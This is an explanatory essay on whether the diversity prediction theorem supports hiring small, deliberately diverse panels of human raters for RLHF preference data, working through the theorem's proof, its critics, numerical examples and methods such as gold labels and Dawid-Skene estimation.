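# Does the Hong-Page diversity prediction theorem justify a small, deliberately diverse panel of human raters for AI preference data?

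## How human choices train a reward model, and the argument for a small diverse panel

Companies that build AI chat systems pay people, called raters (or annotators or labellers), to compare answers. A rater reads a prompt (a question or a request) and two answers that an AI system wrote, then picks the better one. Each pick is a preference label, and the raters whose judgments a company combines make up a panel. The company uses thousands or millions of these labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, and then trains the AI system to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

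Anyone collecting AI preference data has to decide how many raters to hire and which ones. The diversity prediction theorem, an identity named for Lu Hong and Scott Page, relates the accuracy of a group's average judgment to how much its members differ. A quick reading suggests that a developer could cheaply hire a few people who see things differently and average their judgments. Whether the theorem supports that policy depends a good deal on what kind of data raters produce and how developers use it.

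### From a choice to a score

Developers can check a maths answer or run a piece of code, but no test marks a poem right or wrong. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows two chatbots' replies to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most people can say which poem they like, even if they could not write a decent one themselves. Preferences, in Lambert's words, "are what we reach for when there is no right answer." This creates a problem, discussed later, because the theorem needs a right answer.

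In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) breaks the procedure into four steps. First, raters compare or rank answers by some criterion, such as which answer is less harmful. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. The developer then fits the reward model to the results. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the AI system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly, but all the same questions about raters still apply.

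In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six families of AI models and found that raters compare answers in several ways. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split every ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs). Anthropic's raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Meta's raters for Llama 2 wrote a prompt, picked one of two answers and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Much of this detail is lost before training. As Lambert notes, almost everyone ends up with pairs in which one answer is "chosen" and the other "rejected".

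To turn such pairs into scores, developers mostly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance that a rater prefers A a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives A a chance of about 0.73 of being preferred. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

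The reward model starts with poor scores and has to learn better ones from the raters' choices. For each label, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all labels. If 100 raters judge this pair and 73 pick A, the best gap for that pair alone is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1, so the scores reflect how the raters split.

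Disagreement among raters affects the reward model only if the developer keeps the vote split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote first and train the reward model only on the winning response. A vote of 73 to 27 and a vote of 100 to 0 then produce the same training data.

The choice of raters matters more than the simple task suggests, for two further reasons. First, the labels cover a sparse sample of prompts and answers and come from a small group of people, but the reward model has to extend them to prompts, answers and users outside that sample. Second, training can turn a small mistake about which answer people prefer into a very large difference in what the system writes. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues work through, the trained system produces an answer with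 a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the developer optimises for the score. If A again scores 1 higher than B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 5.

### What a recruiter has to decide

Coyne lists the choices in designing an annotation project: how many annotators to use, what qualifications to ask for, whether to draw people at random or make them representative of a population, whether to drop people who give too many unexpected answers, how to word the instructions, and how to combine the results. The argument about diversity is clearer if we distinguish the size of the pool, meaning everyone who labels anything, from the number of labels per comparison, meaning how many of those people judge the same pair. A developer can hire a thousand raters and still have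 only one person judge each pair. In that case there is no panel on that pair and nothing to average, at least until the reward model blends labels from similar prompts.

AIhub, a site that covers AI research, reported from a talk on annotation that developers who collect several labels per item typically use three to five raters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on reward models, reports that three annotators judged each sample independently and that the research team aimed for people of diverse backgrounds, partly to improve quality. Small panels with some attention to diversity are therefore already ordinary practice, whether or not the theorem justifies them.

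Money is the obvious reason to keep panels small. Lambert says that a typical contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. A developer that pays for extra labels on old pairs has less money to label new ones.

OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' own judgments on test cases. This is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it can also remove people who judge differently. Anthropic did not filter by agreement for its 2022 paper. As Chalkidis reads the paper, Anthropic hoped for varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd", which is about as close as a large developer has come in print to the argument at the end of this section.

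### What developers disclose about their raters

Outsiders can find out little about how developers make these choices. Chalkidis's audit covers documents from the InstructGPT paper of 2022 to the GPT-5 documents of August 2025, and most of its information about raters comes from the earlier ones.

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 40 contractors; screening, demographics and full instructions | Nothing further |
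| Claude (Anthropic) | US crowdworkers; demographics; no filter for agreement | General statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Llama (Meta) | Language and guideline tests, perhaps only for people who wrote model answers; no numbers or demographics | Nothing further |
| Gemini (Google) | Diversity of gender, age and ethnicity considered "for certain" projects, perhaps not this one | Nothing further |
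| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing |

The early rater pools were small and not very mixed. About half of the InstructGPT raters lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were White. These are the best-documented pools, and they are four years old.

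*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no points of disclosure. On the 12 points about how companies acquire data, the average score was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI 0%. Those scores also cover web crawling, licensing and synthetic data, so they are only a rough guide to openness about raters. Three of the 12 points concern data that people make for the company. They cover where the data comes from, what instructions the workers get, where the workers live, and how the company pays and protects them. None of the three covers how many people judged each comparison or how their judgments differed, so a company could score 100% without disclosing enough for an outsider to calculate any term of the theorem.

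Disclosure seems no better in 2026. Coyne finds that technical reports often justify their choices about annotators partially, implicitly or not at all. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the training that follows a model's initial large-scale training on text, and adds that vendors' contracts often forbid buyers to release the data. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the few exceptions. It is also unclear how much human labelling still happens, since developers now make much of their training data with AI models. It had not stopped by May 2025, when Anthropic's document for Claude 4 described data workers in much the same terms as its document for Claude 3, which listed choosing preferred outputs among their tasks.

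### The argument for a small diverse panel

The theorem concerns people who each give a number. Call the numbers x₁ to xₙ, their average x̄, and the true value, or target, θ. The diversity prediction theorem states that the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their numbers around x̄:

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

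The left side is the collective error. The right side is the average individual error minus the prediction diversity. This subtraction is why the theorem attracts interest, because it means that, for a given average individual error, more disagreement among the members lowers the collective error.

From there to a hiring policy takes several steps, and people who make the leap in conversation tend to leave some of them out. Written in full, the argument runs like this:

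1. Collective error equals average individual error minus prediction diversity.
2. So more prediction diversity means less collective error.
3. Preference labels have a target, some value that the panel's combined judgment is supposed to match.
4. The identity fits the way developers combine preference labels.
5. Recruiting different people produces prediction diversity.
6. A few such people are enough.

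If all six hold, a developer who wants accurate labels should hire a few raters and choose them for their differences.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published all of it, although several of its steps are in print, sometimes by people who reject them. Premise 1 is true by algebra. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, call it tempting to infer premise 2 from premise 1, but point out that it does not follow. The two quantities on the right of the formula are not independent, so a change that raises the diversity may also raise the individual errors.

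The standard procedure already assumes premise 3. Halpern and colleagues observe that ordinary reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one common truth. That is reasonable when raters are checking whether an answer contains a false date. It is much harder to say what the truth would be for the goldfish poems, unless it is something like the share of readers who would prefer each poem. For Coyne, the target depends on what job the raters are supposed to be doing, and a developer who has not settled that can't say what counts as an error.

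As for premise 4, a rater who clicks on answer A has not given a number, and a majority vote is not an average. One can code the clicks as ones and zeros and average them, but someone still has to show that the theorem is useful when applied to those numbers.

The fifth premise has the most credible support. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) consider annotators who label conversations with a healthcare AI system. They argue that people with different backgrounds are likely to bring different knowledge and approach the task differently, so their errors are less likely to coincide. They base this on research in philosophy, psychology and organisational science, not on the mathematics of squared errors. They also add a qualification that the six-step argument omits: on routine or low-skill tasks, social and cultural differences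 may make little difference to the relevant skills.

Even where the condition holds, the recruiter still has to find these people. One of the dataset makers interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) valued annotators of diverse backgrounds or beliefs but pointed out that in some countries it may be illegal to ask about the relevant attributes. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising other research, reports that practitioners often used language or location as a stand-in and seldom considered experience or expertise. Diversity in the theorem means differences between raters' judgments, but a recruiter sees differences between the people themselves, and often only those that a form can record.

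The formula doesn't show that a few people are enough. It holds equally for two raters or two thousand, and the number of raters appears in it only as a divisor. It may seem to justify a small panel because it doesn't require a large one, but it doesn't favour a small one either.

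## What the diversity prediction theorem proves

Premise 1 of that argument is the only one nobody disputes. Its proof takes a few lines of school algebra and shows how little the theorem assumes about the raters.

Start with one rater's miss, xᵢ − θ, and split it in two by going through the panel's average x̄:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

The first bracket is the distance from the rater to the panel's average, and the second is the distance from that average to the target. Now square both sides:

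(xᵢ − θ)² = (xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − θ) + (x̄ − θ)²

Then average over all n raters. The last term is the same for everyone, so averaging leaves it alone:

(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + 2(x̄ − θ) · (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)²

The middle term contains the sum of the raters' distances from their own average, counting those above as positive and those below as negative. That sum is always zero, because this is what an average is. The middle term disappears, which leaves:

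average individual error = prediction diversity + collective error

Subtract the diversity from both sides and you have the theorem.

The proof doesn't use probability, so the identity holds even if the raters copy each other, guess at random or share the same mistaken belief. It also holds if θ is replaced by any number other than the truth. The proof does require a plain average and squared errors, which becomes a problem when raters vote.

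Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, derives the same result from Pythagoras' theorem. The panel's n numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A second point has every coordinate equal to x̄, and a third has every coordinate equal to θ. The three points form a right-angled triangle. Dividing the squared length of each side by n gives the three terms of the diversity prediction theorem. The two short sides give diversity and collective error, and the long side gives average individual error. Increasing diversity alone therefore raises average individual error and does not reduce collective error.

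### Where the identity comes from

Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity in 1994, before it was called the diversity prediction theorem. Their paper, *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied it to groups of neural networks whose outputs are averaged. They called the disagreement among the networks "ambiguity" and allowed the networks different weights, provided the weights were positive and added up to one. They concluded from the formula, "We want the networks to disagree!" In the preceding sentence, they specified in brackets that the individual errors must not increase.

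Krogh and Vedelsby's experiment shows how much depends on that proviso. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple square-shaped curve from 200 examples, holding back a different batch of examples from each network. This made the networks disagree more, but it also made each one less accurate, because it had less data to learn from. They conjectured that with the right batch size the gain would outweigh the loss. On average over 12 runs, the group did as well with 40 examples held back as with none. They had also tried many other set-ups, and reported that the curve relating error to batch size could take "almost any form".

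Scott Page, a complex systems researcher at the University of Michigan, gave the identity its present name and popularized it in his book *The Difference*. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007), an article adapted from the book, applies the identity to seven analysts' predictions of the top twelve picks in the 2005 National Football League draft, where American football teams take turns choosing new players. The analysts' squared errors, summed over the twelve players, ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Their diversity was 102.9. The average of their predictions had an error of 34.4, lower than any single analyst's. Page concludes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability" and calls this "a mathematical fact".

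The formula gives both terms the same weight, but that doesn't necessarily mean they matter equally when assembling a group. Page's favourite example shows the difference. Visitors to an English livestock fair paid to guess the weight of an ox, and in 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of their guesses was almost exactly right. In *Leveraging Diversity*, Page puts the numbers into the theorem and gets a collective error of 0.6, which equals an average individual error of 2,956.0 minus a diversity of 2,955.4. Suppose every visitor had moved their guess halfway toward the crowd's average. Diversity would drop by three quarters, to about 739, but the average individual error would drop by exactly the same amount, so the collective error would still be 0.6. The collective error depends only on how far the average is from the true weight, not on how widely the guesses spread around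 that average.

### The other Hong–Page theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page are better known for a different result, which people often cite alongside this one. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they studied teams that search for a solution and summed up their finding as "diversity trumps ability".

In their simulation, 2,000 points lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a program that checks the points at three fixed distances ahead, say 1, 4 and 11, and moves whenever it finds a higher value. It stops when none of the three points has a higher value. In a team, each solver starts from the point where the previous one stopped, and the team stops only when no member can improve on the current point. Teams of the ten individually best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, while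 teams of ten random solvers reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar distances and so stopped at the same points.

The paper also proves a theorem to this effect. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every solution short of the best, some solver can find an improvement, and that one solver does better on average than any other. Under these assumptions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a large enough random team drawn from it beats an equally large team of its best individuals.

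Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed", and Romaniega argues that the result follows almost entirely from the assumptions, though the theorem also has defenders. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, is milder. It accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds the models inadequate for showing when.

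The outcome of this dispute does not matter for preference labelling, because the set-up is different. Hong and Page's solvers build on each other's work rather than averaging their answers, and all of them can tell which of two solutions is better. Raters who label separately never see each other's labels, and they may disagree about which response is better. A developer who wants to justify a panel by averaging has to rely on the diversity prediction theorem alone.

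### Four panels with the same two raters

Suppose a developer asks three raters to estimate how many of 100 users would prefer answer A to answer B. The true number is 60, and two of the raters say 50 and 55. The table shows what happens with each of four possible third raters.

| Third rater's estimate | Panel's average | Average individual error | Prediction diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
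| 60 | 55 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 75 | 60 | 116.7 | 116.7 | 0 |
| 90 | 65 | 341.7 | 316.7 | 25 |
| 99 | 68 | 548.7 | 484.7 | 64 |

A third rater who says 60 is exactly right, but the panel is more accurate with one who says 75, because that overestimate cancels the other two raters' underestimates. This effect is real, and it is why people are enthusiastic about diversity. But replacing the rater who says 60 with one who says 90 makes the panel 19 times as diverse and leaves the collective error unchanged. Of the four possible panels, the one with the rater who says 99 is the most diverse and the least accurate.

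The table also shows why. Moving the third estimate from 60 to 75 adds 100 to the diversity but only 75 to the average individual error, so the collective error falls by 25. Moving it from 75 to 90 adds 200 to the diversity and 225 to the average individual error, so the collective error rises by 25. Nobre and Fontanari pointed out this link between the two terms. Moving the third estimate further from the others helps only while it brings the panel's average closer to the target. To use this, the developer would have to know whether the average is too low or too high, and could then adjust it without hiring anyone.

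Premise 2 therefore needs a condition, such as a fixed average individual error. If three raters all say 50 when the true value is 60, their average individual error is 100, their diversity is 0, and their collective error is 100. If a rater who says 70 replaces one of them, the average individual error is still 100, but the diversity rises to 88.9 and the collective error falls to 11.1.

The large gain from this one replacement depends on the new rater being 10 too high where the old one was 10 too low. A new rater who says 30 differs from the other two by as much as one who says 70, so the panel's diversity is the same, 88.9, but its collective error is 277.8. A developer who doesn't know the target can't tell from the ratings which of these two panels is more accurate.

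### Why accuracy and diversity are not equal partners

Romaniega makes the same complaint in the appendix on the theorem, using two forecasters and a target of 0.5. At first their diversity is 0.04 and their collective error is 0.0025, which guesses of 0.35 and 0.75 would produce. Then their diversity rises to 0.14 and their collective error to 0.1056, which guesses of 0.45 and 1.2 would produce. The error becomes over forty times larger even though diversity more than triples.

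It is just as easy to invent a case where diversity helps, but Romaniega also makes a more general point. The collective error can never exceed the average individual error, so a developer who brought the average individual error close to zero would also bring the collective error close to zero, whatever happened to the diversity. Raising diversity doesn't guarantee a small collective error. Diversity can't exceed the average individual error either, so if diversity keeps growing, the average individual error must eventually grow too, which raises the largest collective error the panel could have. This is hard to reconcile with Page's claim that diversity and average individual error matter equally.

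Romaniega does overstate the point once, by claiming that any rise in diversity leaves that maximum the same or higher. In the earlier example of three raters who all say 50, replacing one with a rater who says 60 raises diversity from 0 to 22.2 but lowers the average individual error, which sets the maximum, from 100 to 66.7. The claim holds only for large enough increases in diversity.

The appendix also quotes a lecture in which Page says that a large collective error requires both a large average error and small diversity, so the madness of crowds comes from like-minded people who are all mistaken. That is one way for it to happen, but as Romaniega points out, the formula requires only that the average individual error be much larger than the diversity, which can itself be as large as you like. Page may have meant that diversity must be small compared with the average error, which is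 true but only restates the identity.

Page has been more careful in print. In *The Diversity Bonus*, a later book, he considers how to pick three students to make a prediction together (Romaniega reprints the passage). Choosing the three most accurate ignores half of the equation, Page writes, because they may all think alike. Choosing the three most diverse "makes even less sense", because a group that diverse must also have a high average error. The same warning applies to a developer who selects raters only for their diversity.

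Page instead recommends searching all possible groups for the one whose diversity comes closest to its average error. The difference between those two quantities is the collective error, so this amounts to picking the group whose average came closest to the truth. Following the advice requires knowing how wrong each person was, and a developer hiring raters for new comparisons doesn't have that information unless it first tests them on questions with known answers.

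The developer can, however, observe the diversity. Krogh and Vedelsby valued the identity above all because one can compute the disagreement without knowing any right answers. They treated disagreement as evidence of error, which is nearly the opposite of how the argument for a diverse panel treats it. Since diversity can't exceed the average individual error, strong disagreement on a question proves that the members are, on average, badly wrong about it. The panel of 50, 55 and 90 has a diversity of 316.7, so its average individual error is at least 316.7 wherever the target lies, and a typical miss is at least about 18 points. Agreement doesn't prove that the members are right, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

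Krogh and Vedelsby therefore treated disagreement as a sign of where their networks needed more training data. At each step they drew 800 random inputs, found the one on which five networks disagreed most, and added it, with its correct answer, to the training data. Networks trained this way made clearly smaller errors than networks trained on randomly chosen inputs. A developer could similarly send comparisons on which a panel of raters disagrees to more people or to an expert.

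### Diversity and error in economists' forecasts

Diverse groups may still do better in practice. Perhaps panels like the one with the rater who says 99 are rare, and those with a rater like the one who says 75 are common. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) looked for such a pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists every quarter to predict figures for the US economy.

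They began with forecasts of nominal gross domestic product made between late 1968 and the end of 2019. They treated each survey as one crowd, with an average of 37 economists and a minimum of nine. For each crowd they measured the spread of the forecasts relative to the average forecast, and the error of that average relative to the true figure. If diversity made crowds more accurate, spread and error should have been negatively correlated. They then repeated the exercise with simulated forecasters who had no tendency to guess too high or too low. For every real survey they drew the same number of random forecasts with the same spread, but centred them on the true figure.

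| Forecast for | Surveys | Correlation of diversity and error, economists | Same, simulated forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current quarter | 205 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Two quarters later | 203 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Four quarters later | 196 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

All the correlations are positive, although the one for economists forecasting four quarters ahead is only borderline significant. When the economists disagreed more, their average forecast tended to be less accurate. This is consistent with the theorem, because the average individual error rose along with the diversity.

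The survey shows that disagreement among forecasters is a poor sign of an accurate average, but not that diversity harms a crowd. The correlation is at least as strong among the simulated forecasters, whose only errors are random noise. Noise raises both the spread and the error of the average. Some quarters are also harder to predict than others. The survey can't show what would have happened if the bank had invited different economists to forecast the same quarter.

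An experiment by Nobre and Fontanari comes closer to that, because it changes the members and keeps the question the same. They had 105 students guess the number of sweets in a jar, then drew thousands of random groups from those guesses and compared each group's diversity with its error. The correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.07 for groups of 10, 20, 40 and 60. When 139 students guessed the length of a strip of paper, the correlation ranged from 0.28 for groups of 10 to −0.11 for groups of 60. The groups overlapped heavily, since they all came from the same guesses, and nobody chose members for their different ways of thinking. But a developer who picked the groups with the most spread would have gained almost no accuracy on the jar, and would probably have done a little worse on the paper strip with small groups.

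### What averaging does guarantee

Because a variance can't be negative, the identity implies that the collective error is never larger than the average individual error. The two are equal only when everybody gives the same number. Page calls this the crowd beating its average member. If you don't know which panel member to trust, the panel's average has a squared error no larger than you would get, on average, by picking one member at random. The gain is exactly the panel's diversity. In one practical example, from slides on the National Academies website, the crowd's average was 21% better than the average person across 28,000 forecasts by professional economists.

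A crowd can beat its average member and still do worse than most of its members, because a few enormous errors can raise the average individual error so much that nearly everyone is better than average. The theorem held in one of the surveys that Reia and Fontanari studied, even though four forecasts were wildly off and 85% of the 39 economists came closer to the truth than the crowd did.

That survey was an extreme case, so Reia and Fontanari also compared the crowd with its members across the whole database, which covers ten economic indicators and five forecast ranges. In 8,650 crowd forecasts, the crowd beat all its members 1.7% of the time and most of them 66.8% of the time. For the simulated forecasters, the figures were 16.3% and 99.8%. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the wisdom of crowds owes much of its reputation to people remembering the successes. That seems a little harsh, since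 even an ideal crowd rarely beats all its members. An average that beats most of them two times out of three is still a sensible choice for someone who can't tell who the good forecasters are. But the contrast with the simulation suggests that the real economists often erred in the same direction, and averaging can't correct errors they share.

The guarantee also compares a panel only with its own members, so it gives a developer good reason to average the judgments of raters it already has. Someone deciding whom to hire has to compare one panel with another, and the theorem offers no guarantee about that comparison. If the third rater says 60, averaging improves on a randomly chosen member by 16.7. If the third rater says 99, the improvement is 484.7, but the panel's estimate is less accurate than it is with the rater who says 60.

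## What a rater's error is, and when it can be measured

The third premise of the argument is that preference labels have a target, θ. The identity holds for any θ, so it doesn't help a developer choose one. Until someone chooses a target, no rater is right or wrong, and two of the theorem's three terms are undefined.

A user might ask an AI system how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, and the system might answer that the limit is 4 grams. Another user might ask for a joke about people from the next town and get one that some readers would find offensive. Raters would score the first answer from 0 to 100 for how likely the dose is to be right, and the second from 0 to 100 for how offensive the joke is.

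### Three jobs for a rater

Coyne argues that raters can do three different jobs. In the first, extension, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every answer. The target is the number the designers would have given, and a rater's error is the distance from it. If the designers wrongly believe that the dose limit is 3 grams, a pharmacist who gives the 4-gram answer a high mark has made an error in this sense. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

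In the second job, evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either a fact or a community's views. The dose is a question of fact, so its target is 100 if the limit is 4 grams and 0 if it isn't, whatever the designers think. Coyne would treat offensive language as a question about a community's views, so the target for the joke is the percentage of people in some defined population who would find it offensive.

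Raters can supply evidence about a community in two ways. They may be good at predicting what other people think, or they may belong to the community and report their own reactions. In the second case, a rater can have a large "error" without having made a mistake. Suppose 60% of the population would find the joke offensive, and five raters report their own reactions, which the developer codes as 100 for offended and 0 for not offended. Three are offended and two aren't, so the panel's average is exactly right. Yet each offended rater has a squared error of 1,600, and each of the others has one of 3,600. The average individual error is 2,400 and the diversity is also 2,400, so the collective error is 0. A recruiter who tried to improve the panel by keeping only the kind of rater with the smaller error would end up with five offended raters. The average individual error would fall to 1,600,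 but the collective error would rise from 0 to 1,600.

In the third job, raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only as a randomly chosen or representative group, and probably only if the developer agrees to it. They can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. That makes sense for deciding whether the system should tell jokes like this one. It doesn't make sense for the dose, because a vote can't change how much of the drug the liver can tolerate, but it might for deciding whether the system should give doses at all. Coyne's example is whether a system should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, which is a political choice even though who won is a fact.

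| Raters' job | Target for the dose | Target for the joke | How to check a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' number | The designers' number | Compare with labels from the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | 100 if the dose is right, 0 if not | None, unless offensiveness is a matter of fact | Compare with verified facts |
| Evidence about a community | The share who believe the dose is right, which is little use to a patient | The share who would find it offensive | Compare with a much larger sample of the population |
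| Authority | None | None | No check for error, only for a fair selection |

### Why the theorem has nothing to say about authority

Someone might try to rescue the theorem by making the panel's own average the target, on the grounds that the panel's decision settles the matter. Then x̄ and θ are the same number. The collective error is zero for every possible panel, the average individual error equals the diversity, and the theorem reduces to

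0 = diversity − diversity

Three raters who always agree and three who never agree both have zero error, so a developer has no reason to prefer either panel.

A better way to apply the theorem is to treat the panel as an estimate of what the whole public would decide if everyone had time to consider the joke. This is a sensible target, but it makes the raters a source of evidence about the public's views. Coyne accepts that evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury. People may respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were randomly selected. The theorem is relevant only to the first reason.

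Developers seldom tell raters which job they are doing. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this to mean company policy, their own values or the community's. Suppose one rater guesses that the company would mark the joke 20, another predicts that 60% of the public would be offended, and a third reports a personal reaction of 90. Each may be exactly right about the question they had in mind. Their diversity is 822.2, but their average, 56.7, is not an estimate of any of the three things they were judging. Coyne proposes splitting the labelling into separate tasks and deciding what the raters are there to do in each.

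### Reference answers

Where a target exists, a developer can measure error directly by comparing raters' answers with ones it already trusts, often called gold labels or reference labels. *Play Favorites* (2025), a paper about bias in AI models that grade text, describes a typical arrangement. Three trained raters scored each item, and a separate team with more expertise then labelled a random sample of 210 items. The ordinary raters matched the experts 91% of the time on average, and over 84% of the time on every quality scored. This agreement measures accuracy only if the experts are right, since mistakes shared by both groups would go undetected.

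Designers can write reference labels for extension, and medical guidance can supply them for the dose. Labels for the joke are harder to get, because a few experts in offensiveness can't represent a population. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders' high agreement showed only that they had learned the rules, since they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would have done.

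A much larger sample would make a better reference. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. If individual ratings of a prompt have a standard deviation of 30, the average rating from 100 randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 9, against 180 for five such people. The 100-person average, though inexact, is therefore good enough to identify a bad panel of five, provided the 100 people come from the right population.

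Hiring 100 people for every comparison would defeat the purpose of a small panel, but a developer could do it for a few hundred comparisons and use those to test its raters. The results apply to other comparisons only if the tested ones are typical. They may not be, because it is tempting to choose comparisons with clear answers, on which most people do well.

### What disagreement leaves unknown

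A developer who skipped the reference answers to save money and counted every dissenting label as an error would be wrong about most of them. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of examples. Plain mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

With the formula, the labels are enough to calculate the difference between the average individual error and the collective error, but not the size of either error. Suppose three raters predict that 40, 50 and 60 of every 100 people would find the joke offensive. Their diversity, and therefore the difference between the two errors, is 66.7 whatever the true number is. If the true number is 50, the average individual error is 66.7 and the collective error is 0. If the true number is 80, the average individual error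 is 966.7 and the collective error is 900.

Krogh and Vedelsby estimated a group's error using a limited number of known answers. They held back different examples from each of their five neural networks and used those examples to estimate that network's error. They then measured how much the networks disagreed, which required no known answers, and subtracted the disagreement from the average error. The result agreed well with the group's actual error.

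The same method could work for raters who have each answered different reference questions. (If they have all answered the same ones, the developer can average their answers and calculate the collective error directly.) If the average individual error on the reference questions is 300 and the diversity on new comparisons is 200, the collective error on the new comparisons should be about 100. But any mistake in the average individual error carries over in full to the estimate. If the new comparisons are harder and the average individual error on them is 400, the collective error is 200, twice the estimate.

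### Estimating accuracy without known answers

There is a more ambitious method that uses no known answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, in which observers make mistakes and the true answer may not be available. It needs several people to label the same items and a fixed set of possible labels. *DAiSEE* (2016), a paper on a collection of videos labelled for how engaged the people in them look, breaks the method into steps:

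1. Guess the right answer to every item from the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rate.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The full version doesn't give each rater a single error rate. It estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each label when the truth is this or that. It can therefore allow for someone who often passes a wrong dose but rarely rejects a right one. Write πₖ for the share of items whose true answer is k, and qⱼ(z | k) for the chance that rater j gives the label z when the truth is k. In step 3, following the formulas in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the chance that an item's true answer is k is proportional to

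πₖ × q₁(z₁ | k) × q₂(z₂ | k) × … × qₙ(zₙ | k)

where z₁ to zₙ are the labels that the item received. The updated guesses then give new values of π and q.

In a small example, three raters mark 100 statements about medicines as true or false. They all agree on 40 statements. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 10, rater 2 on another 10, and rater 3 on the remaining 40. For simplicity, we assume that each rater has one accuracy figure and that true and false statements are equally common.

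Measured against the majority vote, raters 1 and 2 are right 90% of the time and rater 3 is right 60% of the time. On the 10 statements where rater 1 stood alone, a 90% rater and a 60% rater disagree with a 90% rater, so the odds favour the majority by only 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of being right. When the method uses chances like this one instead of treating the majority as certainly right, the accuracies become 89%, 89% and 52%. A few more rounds take them to 89%, 89% and 50%, which makes rater 3 no better than chance. The majority vote had overstated rater 3's accuracy because rater 3's own vote decided the majority on all 20 statements where the other two disagreed.

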